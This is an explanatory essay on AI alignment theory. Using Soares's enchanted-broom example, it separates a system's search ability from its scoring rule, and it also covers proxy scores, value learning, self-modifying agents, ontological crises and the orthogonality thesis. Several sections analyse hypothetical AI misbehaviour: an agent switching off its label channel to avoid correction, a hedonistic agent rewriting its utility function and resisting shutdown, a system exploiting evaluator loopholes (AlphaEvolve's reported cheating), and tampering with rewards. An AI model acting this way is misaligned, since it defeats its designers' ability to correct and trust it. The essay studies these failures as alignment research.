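# Search ability and scoring rules: separating how well a system finds actions from what it scores them by

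## The parts of a search system

A search system is a program that predicts what each available action would lead to, gives each predicted outcome a numerical score, and picks an action with a high score. Chess engines, route planners and many robot controllers work this way. Such a program can go wrong because it misses an action that would have scored well, or because the scoring favors something its designers never wanted. A more powerful search will find the missed actions, but it won't correct the scores.

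The function that supplies the numbers is the scoring rule; "objective" and "utility function" are other names for it. (Statisticians use "scoring rule" for a formula that grades probability forecasts against what happened, which is a different thing.)

### Mickey's broom

In a talk at Google, published in 2017 as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Nate Soares gave a small example of such a system from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps pouring long after the cauldron is full. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the same cauldron example in a 2016 talk at Stanford, *AI Alignment*.

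Soares supposes that Mickey writes a computer program and has the broom run it. The program needs a score, and Mickey's is about as modest as a score can be:

$$U_{broom} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

The program then outputs

$$\underset{a \in A}{\text{sorta-argmax}} \;\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,U_{broom} \mid a\,]$$

In the formula, *A* is the set of actions available to the broom, and *a* is any one of them. The vertical bar means "given that". E stands for expectation, the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. So E[U | a] is the program's expected score if the broom takes action *a*. The only possible scores are 1 and 0, so if *p* is the chance of a full cauldron after the action, the expected score is 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which equals *p*.

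"Argmax" is the mathematical name for the input that makes a function largest. "Sorta" is there because a real program will not have time to evaluate every action, so it picks one that scores as high as its resources allow. Soares acknowledges that this is hard to build, calling accurate prediction and smart search through the actions "basically the whole problem of AI".

The program has five parts. The *available actions* are the set *A*. The *predictor*, or world model, estimates what an action will lead to and supplies the probabilities inside E. The *scoring rule* is U. The *search* proposes actions and looks for ones with a high expected score, within a budget of actions, samples or computation steps. The *selection rule* determines how the program chooses among the scored actions. In the broom's program, "argmax" covers both search and selection, since it means looking through the actions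 and taking the one with the highest score.

Real planners have the same anatomy. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a robot arm receives a photograph of the goal, such as a cup standing where it should end up, and a planner works out how to get there. The available actions are small movements of the gripper. The researchers capped each one at about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were unusual for the model. The predictor is a neural network of about 300 million parameters, which takes an encoded version of the current camera image and a candidate plan, and predicts the encoded image that would follow. The scoring rule is the distance between that prediction and the encoded goal photograph. (Low is good here, so the planner minimises where the broom's program maximises.)

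The planner searches with the cross-entropy method. It draws 800 candidate plans at random, keeps the best few, centres the next draw on them, and does this for ten rounds. It then returns the average of the final distribution, the arm carries out the first movement, and the process starts again from a new image.

In a planner like this, only the distance ranks the candidates, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out for a planner of the same general design. A researcher can therefore work on the distance alone, as *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) does by keeping the encoder and the world model fixed throughout its experiments.

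### What more search changes

Suppose the broom has five actions, and the search comes to them in the order below. The probabilities are made up for the purpose.

| Action | Chance of a full cauldron (the expected score) | The program picks it when the search covers |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | – |
| Pour one pail | 0.60 | the first two actions |
| Fill to the brim | 0.99 | the first three |
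| Fill to the brim, then check once | 0.995 | the first four |
| Pour without end | 0.999 | all five |

With a budget of two actions, the broom pours one pail and stops. With three, it fills the cauldron, as Mickey intended. With all five, it floods the workshop. The middle column and the rule behind it are the same in every run, and the program only reads further down the list each time. Someone who watched the three runs might well conclude, wrongly, that the broom had become obsessed with water.

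Soares makes the general claim that improving a system's ability to find high-scoring actions efficiently "doesn't in itself change the scoring rule it's using to evaluate actions". He is answering some people who insist that a clever enough machine would abandon cauldron-filling as unworthy of its intelligence. A programmer could deliberately build a system that behaves like that, he replies, but could just as well build one that does not. People get bored when they have to keep looking for something better. A programmer can write a similar tendency into a program, perhaps as a penalty for each pail or a counter that ends the run, but doesn't have to, and a program without it does not gain it by getting better at search.

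The words "in itself" limit Soares's claim. He allows that a program could rewrite its own code, including its coded objectives, but it would do so because its original code led to that change. He denies that skill at search is enough to cause it.

Soares also presents the claim as part of a broader one, that goals and capabilities are "orthogonal". In an interview with the magazine Nautilus, *Scary AI Is More "Fantasia" Than "Terminator"* (2018), he described a capable system as one that is very good at identifying sequences of actions that produce a certain outcome, and added that in complicated settings this takes accurate models of the world. Capability in this sense includes the predictor as well as the search, and a better predictor does change the numbers in the table. If it accounts for a leak in the cauldron, the figure for filling to the brim might drop from 0.99 to 0.70, and the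 ranking might change too, but a full cauldron would still be worth 1 and an empty one 0.

AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for mathematical constructions, uses separate software for searching and scoring. A language model proposes changes to a population of programs. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, runs and scores each program, and the better-scoring programs become the parents of the next generation. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) varied the language model on one test problem, an inequality whose best constant is unknown. Runs with a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as those with an expensive one. On a harder problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

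A hint in the prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to choose as few points as possible from a grid of *q*² points so that the set had a certain geometric property. Without a hint, it found sets that left out only on the order of *q* log *q* points. When the researchers told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) points was possible, which is far more when *q* is large, it eventually found sets that small. The score was the size of the set both times.

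*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, calls this arrangement "separation of concerns". The code that simulates and scores stays fixed from one round to the next, and only a designated block of the program changes. This is good evidence that engineers can build systems in which Soares's claim holds. But the engineers fix the scoring rule on purpose, so it isn't evidence about whether a system built in some other way would also keep its scoring rule fixed.

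### Proxy score and intended value

Mickey's program flooded the workshop because its score left out most of what he cared about. Soares writes out a fuller version: 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty, −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if it's funny, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, and many more terms. The *intended value* is what the designers want an action to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *proxy score* is a scoring rule that stands in for the intended value and matches it only in part. In the slides of *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares uses V for the intended value function and U for the function the system maximises.

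The table shows how a proxy can look good at first. This example assumes that endless pouring always floods the workshop, that the other four actions never do, and that nothing else on Mickey's list comes up. Endless pouring is then worth 0.999 − 10 to Mickey, or about −9, and the best of the five actions is to fill the cauldron and check once. The proxy and the intended value agree exactly over the first four actions, so a tester whose search never got past the fourth would have found no fault in the score. Yudkowsky makes the same point with even fewer options. If the robot could only leave the cauldron full or empty, the narrow score would still be highest for the intended outcome. The extra options make the score and the intended value differ.

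Soares thinks even a clever system may not correct a mismatch between U and V, because what it learns can improve its predictor without changing the scoring rule U. A system among people may learn a great deal about human language and wishes, for example, and use it all only to forecast what people will do. He also argues that errors in the predictor tend to make actions score worse, so correcting them helps by the system's own measure. An error in U about V doesn't lower any score, so the system can do very well by U while doing badly by V. The argument seems right for a system that can update its predictor from experience, but many planners cannot, and their prediction errors can last as long as errors in U.

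AlphaEvolve has run into the proxy problem. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the set-up without producing a genuine solution. One cause was an evaluator that checked a global condition, such as whether a function is positive everywhere, only at discrete points. A function that dips below zero between those points would pass.

Designers also choose proxies deliberately. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, the obvious score is the number of cylinders that touch. Georgiev and colleagues had faster and more successful runs with a score based on distances, which rises gradually as a configuration gets closer to working, so the search can improve configurations in small steps. The form of the score therefore affects how well the search does, even though the scoring rule and the search are separate parts.

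### Which part to blame, and which part to change

Once we divide the system into parts, we can ask which part causes any strange behaviour, and which part its designers should change if it doesn't stop when it should.

Looking only at results can lead one to blame the wrong part of a system. In *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a planner that uses the cross-entropy method on a simulated task named Wall. Average success peaked at 57.6% after eleven rounds of search and fell to 35.6% after thirty, even though the predicted cost, the planner's own measure of how far it would end up from the goal, kept falling. Zhang and colleagues blame the predictor, though the results alone might suggest a fault in the search or the goal. In their account, the extra rounds found plans that looked good only because the model was mistaken about them. Consistent with this,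 success after thirty rounds was 50.8% when they scored each plan on five predictions instead of one. That run also used more computation in each round, so it is not a clean test.

We can measure one part's effect by changing it and keeping the others fixed, but this is hard to do in practice. *V-JEPA 2* compares its own predictor with Cosmos, a video generation model, and uses the cross-entropy method to plan with both. When the task was to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere, the robot arm succeeded in 80% of trials with V-JEPA 2's predictor and in none with Cosmos. But Cosmos was so slow, at four minutes per action compared with sixteen seconds, that its search drew only 80 samples per round, while V-JEPA 2's drew 800. The scoring rule also differed, because each planner measured distance to the goal in its own model's encoding. The result is a good reason to prefer the V-JEPA 2 planner,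 but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the predictor.

Mickey could prevent the flood by changing almost any part of the program. If he removes endless pouring from the available actions or takes off ten points for a flood, the program fills the cauldron and checks once. If he replaces "take the highest" with "take the first that reaches 0.95", it fills the cauldron to the brim. Limiting the search to three actions has the same result, but only because of the order of the list. If endless pouring were among the first three, the program would still flood the workshop.

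A maximum score of 1 doesn't help much either, because the probability that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 1, and another pail can always raise it a little. All of these repairs also require a list of actions, a score or a selection rule to edit, but a trained neural network may have no scoring rule written anywhere in its code.

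## Why better search leaves the scoring rule unchanged

When somebody has written the score down, as Mickey did, the argument that better search can't change it is short. The expected score of an action *a* is a sum over the possible outcomes *o*:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The predictor gives P(o | a), the probability of each outcome o after action a, and the scoring rule gives U(o), the score of that outcome. The search only chooses which actions to evaluate and compares their totals, where an action's total is the sum of P(o | a)U(o) over all outcomes. Improving the search or the predictor can lead the program to a different action, but neither component changes U.

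One search is better than another if it finds actions with higher expected scores, and that comparison requires scoring both searches' actions by the same rule. If an upgrade also changed the scoring rule, nobody could say that the search had improved. So for a program that keeps search and scoring separate, the claim that better search leaves the scoring rule unchanged is close to a tautology. It is harder to say which programs keep them separate, and what can connect the two.

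### Swapping the score and the search

Suppose Mickey has a second score available, which is 1 if the workshop floor is dry at the end and 0 if it is wet. The roof drips a little, so doing nothing leaves a 0.90 chance of a dry floor. Pouring one pail may splash, so the chance is 0.85, and filling to the brim may splash more, so it is 0.70. Filling and then checking once includes wiping the floor, so the chance is 0.95. Pouring without end always leaves the floor wet, so the chance is 0. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are made up.

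The program runs four times, once for each combination of the two scores and two searches. The narrow search covers the first two actions on the list, and the wide search covers all five.

| | Score: cauldron full | Score: floor dry |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow search | Pour one pail (0.60) | Do nothing (0.90) |
| Wide search | Pour without end (0.999) | Fill to the brim, then check once (0.95) |

Down each column, the scoring rule stays the same and the search gets wider. The expected score rises at each step, and it can't fall, because the wider search covers everything the narrower one does. Across each row, the search stays the same and the broom acts differently because Mickey has changed the scoring rule. Wider search also doesn't help the program do well by a rule it isn't using. When the broom uses the "cauldron full" rule, wide search cuts the chance of a dry floor from 0.85 to 0.

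The bottom right-hand cell could mislead an observer. The broom there gives no score to full cauldrons, but it fills the cauldron because that action also includes wiping the floor. Someone who had seen it do nothing under the narrow search might think that becoming cleverer had made it care about what Mickey wants. If the list had included wiping the floor without pouring, the broom would probably have done that instead.

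Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes a real case where new options changed the result. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidate designs, to produce an oscillating circuit. Soares writes that the algorithm would have designed a standalone oscillator if it had worked with an abstract description of a circuit board. It worked with physical hardware instead, and used the printed tracks on its motherboard as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby machines. The task was the same either way, but the real hardware allowed solutions that the abstract description left out.

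### Would a clever system get bored?

Soares pointed out in his Google talk that a programmer can add boredom or leave it out. A stronger version of the objection is that a really intelligent system would reflect on its task, judge that filling cauldrons is silly, and stop.

In the transcript that MIRI published, Soares calls the idea of a system "breaking free" of its source code "just confused", since the processor only ever executes the next instruction. That is true, but some of those instructions could tell the program to reassess its goals, and it would need a standard for doing so. To rate cauldron-filling as foolish, the broom's program would have to rank it below something else, and its only ranking puts a full cauldron at the top. Even if the predictor is certain that Mickey will find the program's behavior ridiculous, that forecast doesn't lower an action's score, because U doesn't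 count ridicule.

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thinks people misjudge what an AI might pursue because they read human motives into machines. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, the old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently assumed that any creature would find her attractive, but attractiveness depends on the observer. Whether a goal seems pointless may also depend on the observer. Bostrom can easily conceive of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and he thinks such a system would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

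Something like boredom can come from a score, though. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, mention a "knowledge-seeking" agent, whose score for a history *h* of actions and observations is

$$u(h) = 1 - \rho(h)$$

Here ρ(h) is the probability that the agent's beliefs assigned to that history. More surprising histories score higher, so the agent would tend to leave a cauldron once it knew exactly what a cauldron does. It would leave because of the formula, though, since an equally intelligent broom with Mickey's score would keep pouring.

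### Would it adopt our wishes once it understood them?

A cleverer system might understand people well enough to realise what Mickey meant, but that understanding would not by itself make the system do it. Soares argues this in *The Value Learning Problem* with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, yet people who learn this do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. They keep wanting what they wanted before. Soares warns against taking the analogy too literally, since natural selection has no intentions, but the point is only that one can know what was intended without wanting it.

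Likewise, the broom could use what it learned about Mickey only to predict what he would do. If it learned that he hates floods, it might expect him to come running with an axe, and so pour faster or bar the door. Lowering U(flood) would require additional code.

Soares gives a more elaborate example, based on a proposal that the researcher Bill Hibbard made in 2001 and later acknowledged to be flawed. Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise positive human emotions from faces, voices and body language, and then building an intelligent system that would act to produce many of those emotions. According to Soares, the highest-scoring plan would be to manufacture huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. A planner with an excellent model of human beings would correctly infer that the figures feel nothing, but it would still score plans by the recogniser's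 output, so its understanding of humans would only help it build the figures cheaply.

Designers can write the missing code. Soares describes a system in which they mark off one part of the world model as the "model of the operator", define explicit rules for extracting the operator's preferences from it, and add a mechanism that adjusts the ratings of outcomes to match. In such a system, a better understanding of Mickey would change what the broom does for him. This reply to the objection is therefore compatible with understanding leading to better goals, provided that somebody connects the two. It also depends on the score being separate from the system's knowledge, which may not hold when a system acquires its goals in training.

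### Scores that refer to ability or time

Soares's claim was that better search does not *in itself* change the score. Some scores put pressure on those two words.

Mickey might subtract 0.01 from the score for every minute between his order and the end of the job, including planning time. Suppose a slow computer needs forty minutes to evaluate all five actions and a fast one needs a second. Filling the cauldron and checking once then scores about 0.4 less on the slow computer. The scoring rule is still the same if we count the elapsed time as part of the outcome. "Full after forty minutes" and "full after one minute" are different outcomes, and the score for each is the same whichever computer is used.

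A score that depends on ability is a bigger problem. Mickey could tell the program to use "cauldron full" if the search covers fewer than four actions and "floor dry" if it covers four or more. An upgrade from two actions to five then moves the broom from the top left of the table to the bottom right, and a dry floor with an empty cauldron goes from worthless to perfect. It's better to limit the claim to scores that don't take any measure of the search or the predictor as an input. We could instead keep the claim by treating both scores as one rule with the search budget as an extra input, but any change could be made part of the rule this way, and the claim would no longer rule anything out.

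The knowledge-seeking agent breaks this condition because ρ is the agent's own predictor, so the same history can get a different score if ρ improves. A goal that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed as a source of curiosity and creativity also breaks it. Under this goal, the agent should seek out observations with regularities that it did not know about but can learn quickly. Which regularities those are depends on how good a learner the agent already is. Soares criticises the goal for a different reason, which is that it has a loophole. The agent could build a device that encrypts highly regular data, watch the long and complicated stream that comes out, and then reveal the key. It would score very well without making anything a person would call a discovery.

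### Scores that learn from evidence

In value learning, designers want evidence to change the score. Soares describes a system with a model of the world, a rating for each potential outcome, and a mechanism that turns certain observations into labelled examples and uses them to adjust the ratings. Mickey might show the broom pictures of workshops marked "good" or "bad". After seeing a few flooded workshops marked "bad", the broom would rate floods lower, and endless pouring would no longer score highest.

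The score changed because the system learned something, but it changed through a mechanism that Mickey built, and the rule for turning labels into ratings is as fixed as his original score was. However, a system that is better at learning may learn more from the same pictures, so in this case better learning can change the ratings without anyone making a further decision.

The alteration may not be an improvement. Soares repeats a well-known machine-learning parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden in a wood. The photographs of empty woods were taken on a sunny day and those with tanks on a cloudy one, and the program learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A value learner could make the same kind of mistake. If its examples are happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, the simplest pattern may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness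 are good, which would give animatronics high scores too. The system could ask its operators about doubtful cases, but Soares imagines one that asks about wind patterns in the first week and elevation in the second, and doesn't ask whether brains matter until long after the programmers have lost interest.

Such a system also has a reason to switch off its own learning. It picks actions by its current ratings, and new labels may lead it to actions that it now rates lower. Suppose the broom still has its "cauldron full" score and predicts that Mickey is about to label a flood as bad. If it leaves the channel for his labels open, it will end up filling the cauldron and checking once, which scores 0.995 under its present rule. If it cuts the channel and never stops pouring, it gets 0.999. A maximiser takes the highest score it can find, so it will cut the channel even for this tiny difference.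 Soares says that the designers could try to protect the learning code from changes, but that such protection would be hard to trust once the system was powerful enough to model itself. He wants actions that remove the learner to score badly, and in 2015 he knew of no complete proposal for this.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Cutting the channel is a small act of self-modification, and a more capable program might rewrite its score altogether. Whether it would do so depends on how it values its own future, as Everitt and colleagues show with a formal model. At each step their agent does something in the world and also chooses which utility function it will have at the next step. (In a second version it chooses its next policy, meaning its rule for picking actions.)

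Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves and gets back a reward between 0 and 1, which is its utility at each step. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Should it type the command?

Everitt and colleagues compare three ways for the agent to add up future utility. In each formula, *h*ₖ is the history up to step *k*, *u*ₜ is the utility function at the current step *t*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less.

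$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{current policy}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{Ignorant:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{current policy}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{Realistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{actual future policies}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

The *hedonistic* agent rates each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The *ignorant* agent rates the future with its current utility function, but predicts its future actions as if modifying itself would not change its policy. The *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts the actions it would actually take after modifying itself.

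Some invented numbers show the difference. Let γ be 0.9, so that a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Playing chess properly earns 0.5 per step on average, or 5 in total. After typing the command, the agent has no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones, or even to illegal ones, and earns a chess reward of 0.1 per step, or 1 in total. Counting from the next move onwards, the three agents see these values:

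| Agent | Keep the score | Replace it with "always 1" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Plays chess |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing the constant function is an optimal policy. In the worst case, such an agent would then act only to survive and keep its perfect score, and might be hard to switch off. An ignorant agent assigns an action the same value whether or not it also modifies the agent, so it may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that runs into a rock and breaks its computer.

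If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic measure, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function, in all the situations that actually arise. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code. Hibbard had earlier proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues extend this to every optimal policy, apart from harmless changes, even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

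A hedonistic chess agent with a weak search may never find the bug, but with a stronger search it finds the bug and replaces its score. Better search has then led to a new score, so the claim about search holds only with the qualifier "in itself". The agent replaces its score because of how it values its future, and a realistic agent that found the same bug would go back to its game.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification, while some exceptional ones will want to modify theirs. He calls such tendencies drives and expects them to appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. He reasons that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if its future self has the same goal. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent must also foresee the effects of modifying itself and judge those effects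 by its current utility function. Otherwise, it may not protect that function.

The Gödel machine is designed to keep its scoring rule in force as its search improves. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to a utility function encoded in its starting axioms. The survey *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) adds that the user can supply any utility function, and that the machine can even delete the part that searches for proofs if it first proves that doing so is useful. The whole search could therefore be replaced several times, with every change judged by the original utility function. The drawback is that the machine can't make even a good change until it has found a proof.

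Bostrom lists a few cases in which even a sensible agent may have reason to change its goals. If other people can see its goals, it might adopt a final goal of keeping its promises so that they will make deals with it. It might have a goal about what sort of agent to become, or it might discard a part of its utility function that takes a lot of storage and will hardly ever matter. The promise-keeping case doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. That assumption fails when a trading partner can inspect the agent's code.

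The realistic agent is not obviously safe either, because it will protect a bad score as carefully as a good one and resist designers who want to correct it. The theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it sends high rewards for lost games, since that changes what the agent observes without changing its utility function. The theorem also covers only agents that maximise. A satisficer, which accepts any action that scores above a set threshold, might accept building a maximiser.

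### When the predictor loses a concept

A score has to refer to something in the predictor's model of the world, and a better model may not contain that thing. This is the most awkward case for the claim that better search leaves the scoring rule unchanged, and it can arise without anyone rewriting the rule.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. Then the agent gets a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The utility function's code is unchanged, but it no longer has the input it needs. Soares gives a similar example with diamonds, which his imagined programmers define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.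 When the system moves to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, it might find no carbon anywhere and rate all outcomes the same. The only remaining differences between actions would come from the tiny chance that the new physics is wrong and fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere, so the system would spend its efforts on that possibility.

De Blanc tries to translate the old score into the new model using a map φ from each state of the new model to states of the old one, with probabilities where the match is uncertain. The new score of a state is the old score of whatever it maps to. He chooses φ, together with a second map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. An action's predicted effects should be similar whether the agent predicts them directly in one model, or translates to the other model, predicts there, and translates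 back. The two models should also predict the same observations for the agent. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to stand in the rightmost one. The agent then learns that there are five cells. In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor mapped to the ends of the old one, so the goal became standing at the new right end, as one would hope. The middle cell had no natural counterpart, and mapped to the old second cell with probability 0.503 and to the old third cell with probability 0.496.

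That split would matter if the agent's goal had been to stand in the third cell of four. Under the same map, the fourth cell of the new corridor would be worth 1 and the middle cell about a half. The original score doesn't determine whether the fourth cell should be worth twice as much as the middle one, because that question could not arise in a corridor of four cells. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones.

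One solution is to define the score on the agent's raw observations, which stay the same whatever model it uses. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the signal in its reward channel, works this way. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want changes in the world, and a reward signal is a proxy for those changes that the agent may manipulate.

The claim about search needs a qualification, because a better predictor can make the scoring code meaningless even if the code stays the same. Whoever repairs it then has to decide what the score should be. This problem also applies to real systems. V-JEPA 2's planner measures the distance between two encoded images, so an engineer who replaced the encoder with a better one would also replace the score, quite possibly without meaning to.

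### The orthogonality thesis

The claim about the broom concerns a single program before and after an upgrade, while Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* covers all possible artificial minds. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He allows for some exceptions, since a very simple system may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

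Either claim could be true without the other. For example, every combination of intelligence and goal might be possible even if a particular system changed goals with each upgrade. The claim about search does give the thesis some support, because anyone can pair any search with any score in a program that keeps the two separate, as in the two-by-two table. But that support covers only programs of this type, and only goals that can be written as a score.

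In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky argues for the wider thesis with a thought experiment in which an alien credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that humans make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips. The planning would be the same if we wanted paperclips for their own sake, so a mind with that goal could be just as good at it. Yudkowsky also states a strong form of the thesis, on which an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder to create than the goal is to compute.

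The argument so far concerns only what is possible. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal is easy in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* fairly criticises people who worry about AI for often sliding from "an unfriendly AI is possible" to "an unfriendly AI is likely". We cannot predict from either the thesis or the argument about search which goals people will build into their systems. *Orthogonality is expensive* adds a practical objection: a system whose intelligence would serve any goal equally well must be fully general, which takes too many resources, so real designs will specialise to different degrees. If that is right, the argument about search could be sound and still describe few of the systems people use.

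### Obliqueness and moral truth

A rival to Bostrom's view, called *obliqueness*, holds that greater intelligence does not lead all agents to the same goals but does tend to change the goals they have, because minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed. Not all of its supporters' arguments bear on the claim about search.

One objection is that only a highly intelligent agent can have the consistent preferences that a utility function describes. Calculating expected utility exactly is infeasible in a complicated world, so weaker agents rely on rough methods and contradict themselves. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, with less money. We should therefore expect preferences to become more consistent as intelligence grows. This is a good argument against Yudkowsky's strong form, which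 rules out such a pattern. It doesn't apply to the broom, whose score is equally consistent whether the search covers two actions or five.

Another objection is that the same behaviour can come from different combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose one broom puts the chance that the cauldron leaks at one half. A second broom puts it at two thirds, but counts every outcome in a leaky cauldron at half its value. If an action leads to an outcome worth *x* with a leak and *y* without one, the first broom scores the action at (*x* + *y*)/2 and the second at (*x* + *y*)/3. The second score is always two thirds of the first, so the brooms rank all actions in the same order and nobody could tell them apart by watching. Someone with access to the code could still read the two scores. The objection therefore shows that a scoring rule can be hard to identify from behaviour, not that better search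 changes it.

Two further arguments do challenge the claim that better search leaves the scoring rule unchanged. Supporters of obliqueness point out that more intelligent agents change the concepts in which they express their values. This is de Blanc's problem again, and they doubt that the old values can be satisfactorily translated into the new concepts. They also warn that a powerful search through *programs* may find one that runs its own search with a different score. The outer score would be unchanged, but the system would no longer use it to choose actions.

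A moral realist might object that there are moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them, and that nobody can fully grasp them without being moved to act on them. If so, a brilliant system built to count grains of sand would eventually stop counting. Bostrom replies that a system might be excellent at prediction and planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to comprehend moral truth fully. He compares it with a character of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this attitude is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

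The reply works if a system can be skilled at planning without having moral insight. A realist can answer that this is impossible at the highest levels of skill, so many of the minds Bostrom considers possible could not exist. This is a serious challenge to the orthogonality thesis, but it changes very little for the broom. The belief that flooding workshops is wrong would enter the broom's predictor like any other belief, and nothing in the program would change U in response. To refute the narrower claim, the realist would have to show that no program with a separate score could become intelligent enough to discover moral truths. AlphaEvolve already does useful mathematics with an evaluator separate from its search, so any such limit on intelligence would have to lie above that level.

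## Telling a search failure from a scoring failure

When a system with a separate score does something foolish, its designers have to decide whether to work on the search or the score. The same behaviour can result from a search error or a scoring error. A *search error* is a failure to find an action that the scoring rule rates higher than the one the system took. A *scoring error* occurs when the scoring rule rates a worse action above a better one.

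### The optimization verification test

Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022), a guide for people who build machine-learning systems, describes a quick way to tell a search failure from a scoring failure, called the optimization verification test. The test compares the score of the system's output with the score of an output that people judge better. If the better output scores higher, the scoring rule ranked the two correctly and the search failed to find the better one. If the better output scores the same or lower, the scoring rule failed. Ng writes that without such a test, some researchers choose at random whether to work on the search or the scoring rule.

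Ng's main example is a speech recogniser. Someone says "I love machine learning", and the program writes "I love robots". The program scores a sentence by its estimated probability of being the correct transcription and tries to find the highest-scoring one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are 50,000^*N* possible sentences of *N* words, so it can't score them all. It uses *beam search*, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the few highest-scoring partial sentences at each step.

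This invented example illustrates both verdicts. Suppose the program keeps only one partial sentence at a time and has reached "I love". It gives "robots" a probability of 0.40 as the next word, and the sentence then ends with probability 0.50. After "machine", "learning" follows with probability 0.90, and the sentence then ends with probability 0.90. The table omits the probability of "I love" because both sentences share it.

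| | If "machine" has probability 0.35 | If "machine" has probability 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "I love robots" | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.200 | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.200 |
| Score of "I love machine learning" | 0.35 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.284 | 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.162 |
| Verdict | Search error | Scoring error |

The program writes "I love robots" in both cases. In the middle column, it dropped "machine" at the first step because 0.35 is less than 0.40, so it never reached the sentence with the higher total. It would have found that sentence if it had kept two partial sentences. In the right-hand column, more searching can't produce the correct transcription because "I love robots" scores higher.

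A single mistake is weak evidence about a whole system, so Ng recommends running the test on every mistake in a set of development examples and counting how many come from the search and how many from the scoring function. If 95% of the mistakes come from the scoring function, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of them.

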